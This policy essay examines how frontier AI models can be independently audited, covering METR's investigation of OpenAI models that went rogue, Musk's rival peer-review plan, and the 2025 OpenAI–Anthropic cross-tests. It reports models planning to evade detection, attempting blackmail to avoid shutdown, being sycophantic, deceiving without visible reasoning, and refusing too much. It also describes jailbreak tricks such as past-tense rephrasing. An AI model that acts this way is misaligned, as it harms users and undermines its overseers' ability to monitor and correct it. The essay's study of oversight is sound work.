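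OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. Three investigators spent six days on its premises and answered seven agreed questions, which did not cover the company's safeguards or the quality of its own inquiry. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the broad terms of the work. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called these conditions extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

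METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators needed AI to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this dependence on AI could weaken their work. One reason is that the AI agents were often unreliable, and people struggled to check their analysis.

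The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, although it stood by its conclusions. The report was still unflattering to OpenAI. OpenAI gave the investigators a broader set of nearly 1,200 transcripts when they noted that their first set of about 285 was incomplete.

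Critics also objected to the investigators' personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also moved to METR. Other critics pointed to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety research.

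A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing matters, but an official would also want to know when discussions about the appointment began. METR has said that it takes no money from frontier developers, and it does not accept donations from their employees. The complaints suggest biases in opposite directions. A spouse on the foundation's board might make an investigator gentler on OpenAI, while ties to a movement that fears AI disasters might make them harsher. Curi does not identify any finding that either tie changed.

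SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR probably could not assess Anthropic if it had to be as independent as an accountant. METR stated in *Clarifying METR’s auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The Hugging Face investigation was not an audit in the strict sense either, because it answered factual questions and did not check OpenAI against a standard.

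Under METR's conflict policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of METR staff's conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that evaluators can pass this test when their donors have invested in AI companies and their staff move to and from such companies. He compares these evaluators to an environmental monitor funded by an oil company's charity.

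Written rules can miss such ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, asks in its standard whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that this does not cover people who have just left or are about to join. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job there, but the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Under the American criminal statute, such discussions would be a conflict for a federal employee.

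AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. The field is small partly because developers decide who gets access. Still, it is fair to tolerate some ties, since banning them all would exclude many of the people who can make sense of those transcripts. But evaluators may share friends, funders and assumptions, which is a reason to give less weight to agreement among them.

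Some evaluators have stricter rules about financial ties than about friendships. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires staff with a financial interest in a company not to take part in evaluating it, although Apollo generally charges the companies it evaluates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could understand its systems nearly as well as it does. This should reduce the errors the team makes because it lacks information, but working alongside Anthropic's staff could also create new loyalties.

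A government could choose the investigators itself, pairing someone from METR with an experienced security investigator from outside the AI safety community, and require the developer to give both the same access. The security investigator would take longer to understand the models but would be less likely to share the METR investigator's assumptions. Because the government would choose them, neither would need the developer's goodwill to be invited back.

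## The case for and against rival companies auditing each other

Independent investigators are hard to find because few people outside the AI companies can do the work. Elon Musk proposes having the companies' own staff examine their competitors' models. He has a stake in the idea because his AI company, xAI, now part of SpaceX, would examine competitors' models and have its own examined by them.

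### What Musk proposed

Musk described the plan to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, in July 2026 (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*). He suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Before one of them released a model far more capable than anything available, the others would have a week or two to test it for harmful effects. They would test it through an API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model, so the developer would not have to hand over the model itself.

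If the testers found something dangerous, the developer could fix it. If the developer refused, its rivals would alert the government, which could then limit the release. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part, with testers flagging risks to both Washington and Beijing. His proposal would go well beyond existing cooperation. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that xAI has not joined, share information about threats but not unreleased models.

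Musk puts government last in this plan because he doubts that officials without deep technical understanding can tell whether a model is fit for release. He argued that competitors can, and that they "have an incentive to keep the others honest". He thought the system had already worked once, when, by his account, Amazon noticed the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos and called the White House, which then stepped in.

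Musk repeated the proposal on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. This time he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). The companies could test whether a model helps people build biological or nuclear weapons, or deliberately deceives them. He said the companies could start immediately, though Congress might eventually create a regulator.

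Accounts differ on whose tests the companies would use. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a shared "test harness", a single set of safety evaluations that every company could run on the others' models. In the transcript in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* (李), Musk wants each company to bring its own tests and suggests making the testing tools public. A shared set would make results easy to compare, but every company would miss any danger the tests didn't cover.

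### How others responded

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba supported the idea before Musk took it up. He called for AI companies to safety-test rival models after OpenAI and Anthropic briefly tried it in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

In September 2026 most other AI leaders were promoting different plans, which *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) summarises. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted independent evaluators to have offices and laptops inside each company, and OpenAI agreed to let them in. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought each company should ensure its own safety, and that legal liability already gave it reason to. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, thought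 market forces were enough.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella liked the idea of evaluators inside companies but did not want a handful of organisations to control the effort. The same objection applies to Musk's plan, since eight or nine companies would examine each other and jointly decide what the public hears.

President Trump used language much like Musk's. On 29 September, after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, he told reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other." But Zuckerberg described the accord in terms of internal risk reviews and outside auditors (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Neither involves testing a competitor's model, so Trump's remark is poor evidence that the companies had accepted Musk's plan.

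Rival audits would protect the public only if the rivals have the skill, motivation and access to find dangers, they report their findings truthfully, and someone acts on the report.

### Do rivals have the skill?

This premise is the easiest to defend. Frontier developers employ people to test models and have the computing power to run tests on a large scale. Musk added that developers stop seeing their own mistakes, as writers do when they proofread their own books. He also worried that a developer who keeps adjusting a model to pass particular tests will make it better at those tests but no safer. A competitor using different tests might notice that the model was no safer.

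A second tester adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a developer's tests miss 10% of dangerous models, and a rival's tests also miss 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous models get past both. But AI companies train their models in similar ways, read the same research and hire each other's staff. If the rival missed half of the dangerous models that the developer missed, 5% would get through.

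A week is also a short time to test a model. It may be plenty for finding holes in the model's safeguards, which can take Britain's AI Security Institute only hours, but it is probably too short to find out whether the model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, because that could mean following people through weeks of laboratory work.

The institute also counts against Musk's claim about officials, since a government can evidently build this skill if it pays for it. His claim is a fairer description of the many governments without such a body.

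### Do they want to find faults?

A company profits when a competitor's model is late. Suppose a two-week delay would bring the developer's competitors $60 million in extra sales. As auditors, they would profit from finding problems, which is the kind of motive Dewatripont and Tirole wanted an advocate to have, while the developer's own testers have a motive not to find any.

But all the competitors share the gain, while only the one that runs the test pays for it. If there are five, each gets $12 million from the delay. Suppose a thorough test costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of finding a fault serious enough to cause the delay. The test is worth $18 million on average to the five together but only $3.6 million to the one that pays for it. Each would rather leave the test to the others, so nobody runs it.

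The companies could split the cost of the audits, or a government could require each of them to contribute testers. Either would solve the funding problem, but a company that tests only because it has to might do the job badly. It would also have a reason to be lenient with a rival, because its own model will soon be audited, perhaps by that same rival.

A rival does not gain from reporting every fault before release. If a competitor's chatbot tends to insult customers, the rival may profit more by saying nothing and letting the launch go badly. It has a stronger incentive to report the gravest dangers. If a model helped someone carry out a biological attack, the whole industry would face regulation and public anger, so even a cynical rival has a reason to report that risk.

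### Can they get enough access?

Testers can use an API to see how a model answers, usually with the developer's safeguards switched on. That is enough to test whether a user could get dangerous instructions from the model, but some of the most worrying evidence isn't in its answers. When Musk spoke about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, he was especially disturbed by their "thinking traces", the written record of their reasoning, in which they planned how to avoid detection. A developer doesn't have to show those traces to API users, so the testers in Musk's plan might never have seen them.

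They might also have arrived too late. The attack happened during OpenAI's internal testing, whereas under Musk's proposal, rivals would get access shortly before release. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that any company that starts using a model internally must also give researchers at other companies access to it. This would give rivals much more time to find problems, but the company would lose the head start that makes the model valuable, which companies guard closely. The essay recounts that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in August 2025 because OpenAI staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before they launched GPT-5.

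Secrecy matters to the evaluator as well as the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a "mutual privacy problem" as each side needing information that the other keeps private. An evaluator may need to know how the developer built the model. The developer may want to know how the evaluator tests it, but a developer who has seen the questions can train the model to answer them. Rivals have a further reason for secrecy, because each could use the other's private information in its own business.

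Musk's answer is that every test is logged, and he thought the logs would easily reveal a tester who tried to steal intellectual property or distil the model. The logs probably would expose someone copying millions of answers, but they can't show what a tester remembers, such as that the new model is unexpectedly good at legal work and comes out in ten days. A company that knew this could cut its prices or bring forward its own launch.

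Companies that are behind would learn the most from auditing their rivals. In July Musk called Anthropic the leader in AI, so xAI would gain more from an early look at Anthropic's next model than Anthropic would gain in return. This gives the leading companies a good reason to refuse his proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere.

Even willing companies find it hard to agree on terms. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, had already tested each other's models once. They negotiated a deal to do so again, but it collapsed after getting as far as contracts, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan thinks the reason for the collapse would defeat any voluntary safety agreement.

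Chinese companies would be even harder to include. The American government had used export controls against Anthropic's best models only weeks before Musk's July interview, and Amodei wanted a crackdown on distillation. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that experts thought a sweeping AI deal between Trump and Xi Jinping was unlikely. Musk still has a good reason for including China. He expects Chinese companies may one day lead the field, and an American scheme would then miss the most dangerous models. Companies in the two countries could exchange tests instead of models, which would be less risky, but each company would then be auditing itself again, using the other's tests.

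### What competition law allows

Competitors that discuss each other's unreleased products also have to consider competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price fixing, regardless of their effects, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that uncertainty about antitrust law does much to deter safety collaborations. Companies might never start a safety project that would survive in court, because they fear the expense and bad publicity of a case. He suggests this may be why, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public.

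Felstead's hardest case is a coordinated pause, in which companies tell each other when a model fails a safety threshold and all stop until they have dealt with the risk. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily treat it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust violation. Rival audits could create the same problem if, for example, five companies test a sixth company's model and agree among themselves that it should stay off the market. That agreement would be much riskier legally than the testing. Musk's plan partly avoids this because the rivals only raise the alarm, and the government decides whether to limit the release. The plan's regular calls between companies look riskier, since a conversation about safety could easily turn to launch dates.

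Felstead suggests several remedies. One American law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, and it limits damages to actual losses instead of the triple damages normally allowed in competition cases. The law doesn't cover agreements that restrict output, but Congress could make a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Without new legislation, the two federal competition agencies could update and reissue the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

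Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Felstead considers this more onerous than new guidelines, but it seems well suited to a first audit between rivals. The companies would have to write down exactly what testers may see and whom they may tell, which they should do anyway.

### What an alarm would mean

A rival that profits from delay has a reason to exaggerate. How much this matters depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose that 10% of new models are unsafe, and that a hostile rival raises an alarm about 90% of the unsafe ones and 40% of the safe ones. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

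Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, and the rival raises an alarm about 90 of them and about 360 of the 900 safe ones. When an official hears an alarm, the chance that the model is unsafe is therefore 90 in 450, or 20%. That is twice as high as before the test, but four out of five alarms are still false.

The rival's silence is much more informative, because a model is probably fine if a company that badly wants to find fault with it cannot. The rival says nothing about 550 models, and only 10 of those, a little under 2%, are unsafe.

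| | Chance that the model is unsafe after an alarm | Chance that it is unsafe after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile rival, 40% false alarms | 20% | 1.8% |
| Careful rival, 5% false alarms | 67% | 1.2% |
| Hostile rival who has agreed to stay silent about half of all models | 20% | 7.1% |
| Rival who has agreed to stay silent about every model | No alarms | 10% |

With a false alarm rate of 5%, the rival would raise only 45 false alarms alongside the 90 real ones, so two alarms in three would be correct. If every alarm holds up a release for two weeks, the hostile rival causes eight weeks of needless delay for each unsafe model it catches, and the careful one causes one week. Eight weeks would be a short delay if it prevented a catastrophe but a long one if it only prevented some bad legal advice.

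All of this assumes that silent rivals looked for problems and found none. If they have agreed not to report each other, the official learns nothing from their silence, and the chance that a model is unsafe stays at 10%. Even if the agreement covers only half the models, a model that draws no alarm has a 7% chance of being unsafe, almost four times the chance without an agreement. Alarms would be as reliable as they were without the agreement, so an official who tracked only how often they proved correct would see nothing wrong.

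A rival can exaggerate a model's dangers without lying, because people who work for one side tend to believe what suits it, as the experiments with auditors and negotiators showed. For example, a tester might try thousands of prompts until one produces a dangerous answer, then sincerely report that the model is dangerous. That may be true, but a model that fails once in ten thousand attempts is very different from one that fails once in three. A report should therefore state the number of attempts along with the prompts.

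Companies might also exaggerate problems in a rival's models less if they expected the rival to do the same to them. But a company that worries about what a competitor will write about its next model may also hold back from reporting real problems.

### Who acts on the report?

Musk wants the government to step in when a developer ignores a danger. Developers will rarely ignore one completely, and are more likely to add a filter and announce that they have solved the problem. The rival may then reply that the filter is useless. Officials would have to decide who is right, but Musk wanted competitors involved because he thought officials can't judge such things.

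His plan can survive this objection because settling a dispute is easier than discovering the danger. An official who would never have thought of an attack can still ask the rival to repeat it on the repaired model, and watch. This follows from Milgrom and Roberts' finding that a decision-maker needs less expertise when opponents can produce evidence. The plan works much less well when the rival's complaint is a prediction that nobody can check yet.

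The official also needs the legal power to delay a release and enough time to use it. A developer in a voluntary scheme can launch on schedule whatever its rivals say. If testing takes up the whole two weeks before a launch, there is no time left to argue about the results.

Officials might also have their own reasons to listen to one company more than another. Musk's money and influence helped return Trump to office, as The Economist notes, and Musk has fought OpenAI's Sam Altman in court. If Musk's xAI raised an alarm about an OpenAI model and the White House blocked it, many people would doubt the decision even if the danger was real.

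Musk's favourite precedent is American film ratings, which the industry set up to keep government censors away. But films are rated by a panel of parents employed by the ratings body, not by competing studios, so the precedent is closer to the standards body that Hassabis wants. Film ratings are also mostly warnings to audiences, and a wrong rating does little harm.

### When a competitor's weakness becomes an excuse

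Reports from rivals could even lower safety standards. Suppose a company audits a competitor's model and finds that it gives hacking advice after 20 attempts, while the company's own model does so only after 200. The company might raise the alarm, or it might conclude that its own safeguards are needlessly strict.

Some companies have already written this second response into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes provisions that let a company reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that anyone who wants to do harm can use the competitor's model anyway, so the total risk hardly changes.

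The brief gives several reasons why the risk might rise. A company can easily misjudge how capable a competitor's model is or how weak its safeguards are. The number of accidents also depends on how many people use a model. If a chatbot with 500 million users starts giving worse medical advice, more people will come to harm, even if another chatbot was already just as bad. Standards could fall suddenly, if one company's lapse leads all the others to relax theirs, or so gradually that nobody notices.

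Rival audits would make the first of these mistakes less likely, because companies would have accurate measurements of each other's safeguards. But those measurements would also make it easier for a company to justify weakening its own safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Auditing models before release offers some protection if developers have to fix the weaknesses that rivals find, because the weaker model never reaches the public and other companies can't cite it as an excuse. If developers don't have to fix them, every company can use the audit findings to justify weakening its own safeguards.

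The companies could agree not to use audit results in this way, and to compare each model with a fixed standard instead of with its competitors. That agreement would be hard to enforce, because a manager who has read that a rival's safeguards are weak can find another reason to loosen the company's own.

### How to design a rival audit

Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy.

| Design choice | What it helps to prevent | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
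|---|---|---|
| Agree on tests and pass marks before anyone sees the model | Rivals raising the bar to delay a competitor | Developers can train models to pass tests they know |
| Require findings that others can reproduce | Exaggeration | Repeating tests takes time, and the prompts may be too dangerous to publish |
| Keep testers apart from the staff who build and sell products | Leaks of plans and methods | Testers still work for a competitor and may later change jobs |
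| Use several rivals | Dependence on one hostile or lazy tester | Rivals may share blind spots or leave the work to each other |
| Appoint a neutral referee | Unresolved disputes, and secrets passing directly between rivals | Somebody has to find a referee with both skill and independence |

Fixed tests conflict with Musk's wish for testers who look where the developer didn't, but a scheme could combine fixed tests with free exploration. The companies could agree on the dangers to test for and the pass marks, leave the exact questions with the referee, and set aside a few days for each rival to try whatever it likes. Those days could reveal behavior that few people would have thought to put on a fixed list, such as a model breaking into another company to cheat on a test.

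Adding rivals helps less than one might expect. If three hostile rivals with the false alarm rate above all raised an alarm, and their errors were unrelated, there would be a 56% chance that the model was unsafe. But all three benefit from the same delay, so their false alarms would probably coincide. If any single alarm could stop a release, three of these rivals with unrelated errors would hold up 78% of safe models. The quality of the evidence should therefore count for more than the number of alarms.

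A referee could improve the results even if the rivals never became more honest. If it repeated every reported test, rejected seven in eight of the hostile rival's false alarms and kept all the true ones, the false alarm rate would fall from 40% to 5%. Each remaining alarm would have a 67% chance of being right. The referee would need to be competent, but not as inventive as the rivals, because they would have told it what to check. It could also run the tests on its own computers, so that the developer never saw the rival's questions and the rival saw only the answers it needed.

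The referee should also test some models that every rival was silent about. If the rivals are doing their job, about one in fifty of those models should be unsafe. If they have agreed to protect each other, the figure will be closer to five in fifty. Companies release so few frontier models that it could take years to tell which is happening from results alone. The referee might find out sooner by asking to see the rivals' test records.

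## What happened when rivals examined each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and July 2025, a year before Musk proposed that AI companies do so routinely. They published the results but do not appear to have done it again. Accounting firms, nuclear operators and software companies have examined each other's work for much longer and with more at stake.

### The 2025 exercise

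Each company ran its own internal safety tests on models that the other was already selling. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the same public API as paying customers (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some of their models' external filters, which would have blocked many of the tests, but left in place the caution that the models had learned in training.

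OpenAI first tested whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user tries to persuade it not to. In one version, the instructions contained a secret password, and the testers tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the operator's instructions.

The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The most effective disguise against Claude was putting the question in the past tense. Both Claude models refused to explain how to do some harmful things but would describe how people used to do them, while o3 usually refused both versions. In another test, the models had to act as maths tutors without giving away the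 answer. The most effective attack, which worked on all but one model, was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor.

The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. When OpenAI asked about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models did, but it also made more things up. The models had to answer from memory, and OpenAI noted that they do extremely well on such questions when they can search the web.

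OpenAI also tested for scheming, using 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research. In one, testers gave a model an impossible programming task and checked whether it would claim to have finished. They ran each scenario 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Anthropic left more of the testing to AI. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of the company's report, agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns apiece. Researchers also hand-wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

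GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users who wanted to make drugs, build biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, and often did so when simply asked. Every model sometimes tried blackmail to avoid being shut down, and every model was sometimes sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them when it shouldn't. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up endorsing a user's delusions. o3 wrongly refused about 4% of requests in extreme cases, the highest rate of any model.

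Anthropic concluded that it was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control from any of these models, but was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

### What the companies learned from each other

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model had attempted blackmail in tests. OpenAI's tests drew attention to other weaknesses, such as the past-tense trick and the high rate of refusals. They also showed that Opus 4 was harder than o3 to monitor by reading its reasoning. Before lying, o3 usually wrote plainly in its reasoning that it was going to, whereas Opus 4 often deceived the user without using any words related to lying there.

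The public probably learned more from Anthropic's tests than OpenAI did, especially about GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released without its usual safety report. OpenAI replied that the results on misuse broadly matched problems it was already working on. It also said it valued Anthropic's tests of subjects its own work had not prioritised, including whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior".

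Neither company showed the hostility that critics of such audits fear. Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI checked many of the apparent jailbreaks by hand and found that mistakes by its automated grader caused most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked down replies that politely steered the user towards something harmless, and Claude gave such replies more often.

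Such mistakes can greatly change a model's score because OpenAI scored each model on the most harmful tenth of its replies. Sixty questions, each asked in 20 disguises, produce 1,200 replies, of which about 120 count. If the grader wrongly marked 60 harmless replies as harmful, they could make up half of those counted, and OpenAI could have published the uncorrected numbers without lying.

Other flaws in the tests were harder to correct. OpenAI developed many of its attacks against its own models, which probably made Claude look better than it would have against attacks designed for it. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score much of the evidence, so Claude was partly judging its competitors. Most of Anthropic's tests also ran the models through a text-based set-up that went against OpenAI's advice to developers and may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Both companies acknowledged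 these problems, and OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions from the comparison.

The companies had little to gain from being harsh, because all the models were already on sale and a bad result could not delay their release. A bad result might still have cost a model's developer some sales. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, the companies thought the results would help businesses choose between models. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the reports came out on 27 August, so it could answer many of the criticisms by pointing to its new model.

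The exercise was neither a pre-release test nor an audit. The companies did not assess each other's models against an agreed standard, or examine how the other trained its models, protected them from theft or decided when to release them. A developer with excellent models and careless security would therefore have done well.

### The dispute over access

On 1 August 2025, between the tests and the publication of the results, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) attributes this to a breach of Anthropic's terms of service. Those terms bar customers from using Claude to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and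 sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was standard in the industry and that Anthropic still had access to its API. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reported that Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

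Even so, it shows why an exception for safety tests is hard to police. If OpenAI asks Claude a thousand questions about self-harm, it can use the answers to assess how safe Claude is and also to adjust its own model, and Anthropic can't tell the purpose from the questions alone.

### The attempt to repeat it

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies discussed a second round in 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data. The deal would have excluded unreleased models, so even this more formal version would have fallen well short of Musk's plan.

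The companies abandoned the deal for undisclosed reasons. Ehsan suggests several possible obstacles, including legal liability. If a rival warns a developer in writing about a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. Musk considers this an advantage of his plan because a developer that ignored a warning would face "enormous" liability, but a company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer never to receive a warning.

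OpenAI does not seem to think competition law is the obstacle. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also described a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about a few grave dangers, such as biological threats and loss of control. The bill would protect a company that tells its rivals about a danger, but it would not require any company to give rivals access to its models.

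A company can also test its rivals' released models without a joint agreement. In 2025, researchers reported that models from across the industry, including Anthropic's own, would blackmail a user in some experiments to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Two of that paper's five authors work at Anthropic and a third works at Britain's AI Security Institute. Such research can continue when negotiations between companies fail, but only while rivals keep selling access.

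### Accounting firms, until 2002

American accounting firms reviewed each other for about 25 years. The profession set up the system in 1977, when Congress was threatening to regulate auditors after a series of corporate scandals. Every three years, a firm that audited public companies had to have its work reviewed, usually by another firm that it chose and paid. The reviewers examined its quality controls and a sample of its audit files. They then published an opinion, which was clean, modified (if they had found significant problems) or adverse.

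Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after receiving a clean review opinion and lost them after a modified or adverse one. This suggests that at least some clients found the opinions informative.

But we can learn little from this evidence about the largest firms, because they always passed. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean opinion around the start of 2002, a few weeks after Andersen's client Enron had collapsed in one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. Deloitte had not examined the Enron audit, because audits that had led to lawsuits went to a separate committee. Andersen's controls may have looked sound on paper, but a review that excluded the most notorious audit in the country was not much use to investors.

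The large firms had several reasons to go easy on each other. There were only five, so each knew that another would soon review its own work. They also faced similar lawsuits, in which a rival's criticism of common auditing practices could be used against the whole profession. The Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the reviews, relied on the profession for its money. In 2000 the profession refused to pay for special reviews of whether firms were independent of their clients.

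Congress ended peer review for auditors of public companies with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years. Its first, limited inspections found significant problems at all four of the remaining large firms. Peer review continues for firms that audit private companies.

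Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that audit firms' clients had responded to peer review reports, which were written by competing firms, but did not seem to respond to reports from the government's inspectors, the PCAOB. They point to what the PCAOB leaves out of its public reports. It describes faults in individual audits but gives no overall verdict on a firm, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year.

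This doesn't mean that peer review made audits better than public inspection does. Clients' choice of auditor is an unreliable measure of audit quality, because some clients prefer a lenient auditor. An inspection can also improve a firm's work without giving the public any new information. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market between 2001 and 2008, and that these firms tended to do worse work than those that stayed. Lamoreaux (2016) found signs that foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than those whose governments kept its inspectors out.

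The accounting evidence suggests treating who inspects AI companies and what the inspectors publish as separate questions. Even if a government used its own testers, the public could learn less than it did when rivals published a plain verdict.

### Nuclear operators, since 1979

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there, who had not been told about Davis-Besse, made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

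Within the year, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect every plant. About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people to each plant for around two weeks. Some are INPO staff and others work at other companies' plants. They watch crews at work, interview people and read maintenance records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

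Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear operators accepted examination by their peers because, after Three Mile Island, they believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Well-run companies therefore had a reason to care about badly run plants, even distant ones. Most of the companies were also local monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers.

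American law also makes nuclear operators share some of the financial risk of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator insures its own plant for about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the remaining $4.5 billion would come to around $47 million for each of the roughly 95 reactors in the scheme. A company with 20 reactors would owe nearly $1 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

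INPO does not publish its ratings. It shares them with each company's leaders, and chief executives hear how their plants compare with others at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can read INPO's plant evaluations but do not release them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and normally kept them secret.

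Rees thinks secrecy helps, because people speak more frankly to inspectors who won't make their answers public. But he shows that embarrassment in front of other executives was sometimes not enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO condemned the company's leadership strongly enough to make its chief executive and president leave, but only after the shutdown. Rees thinks INPO's authority depends on the NRC's backing.

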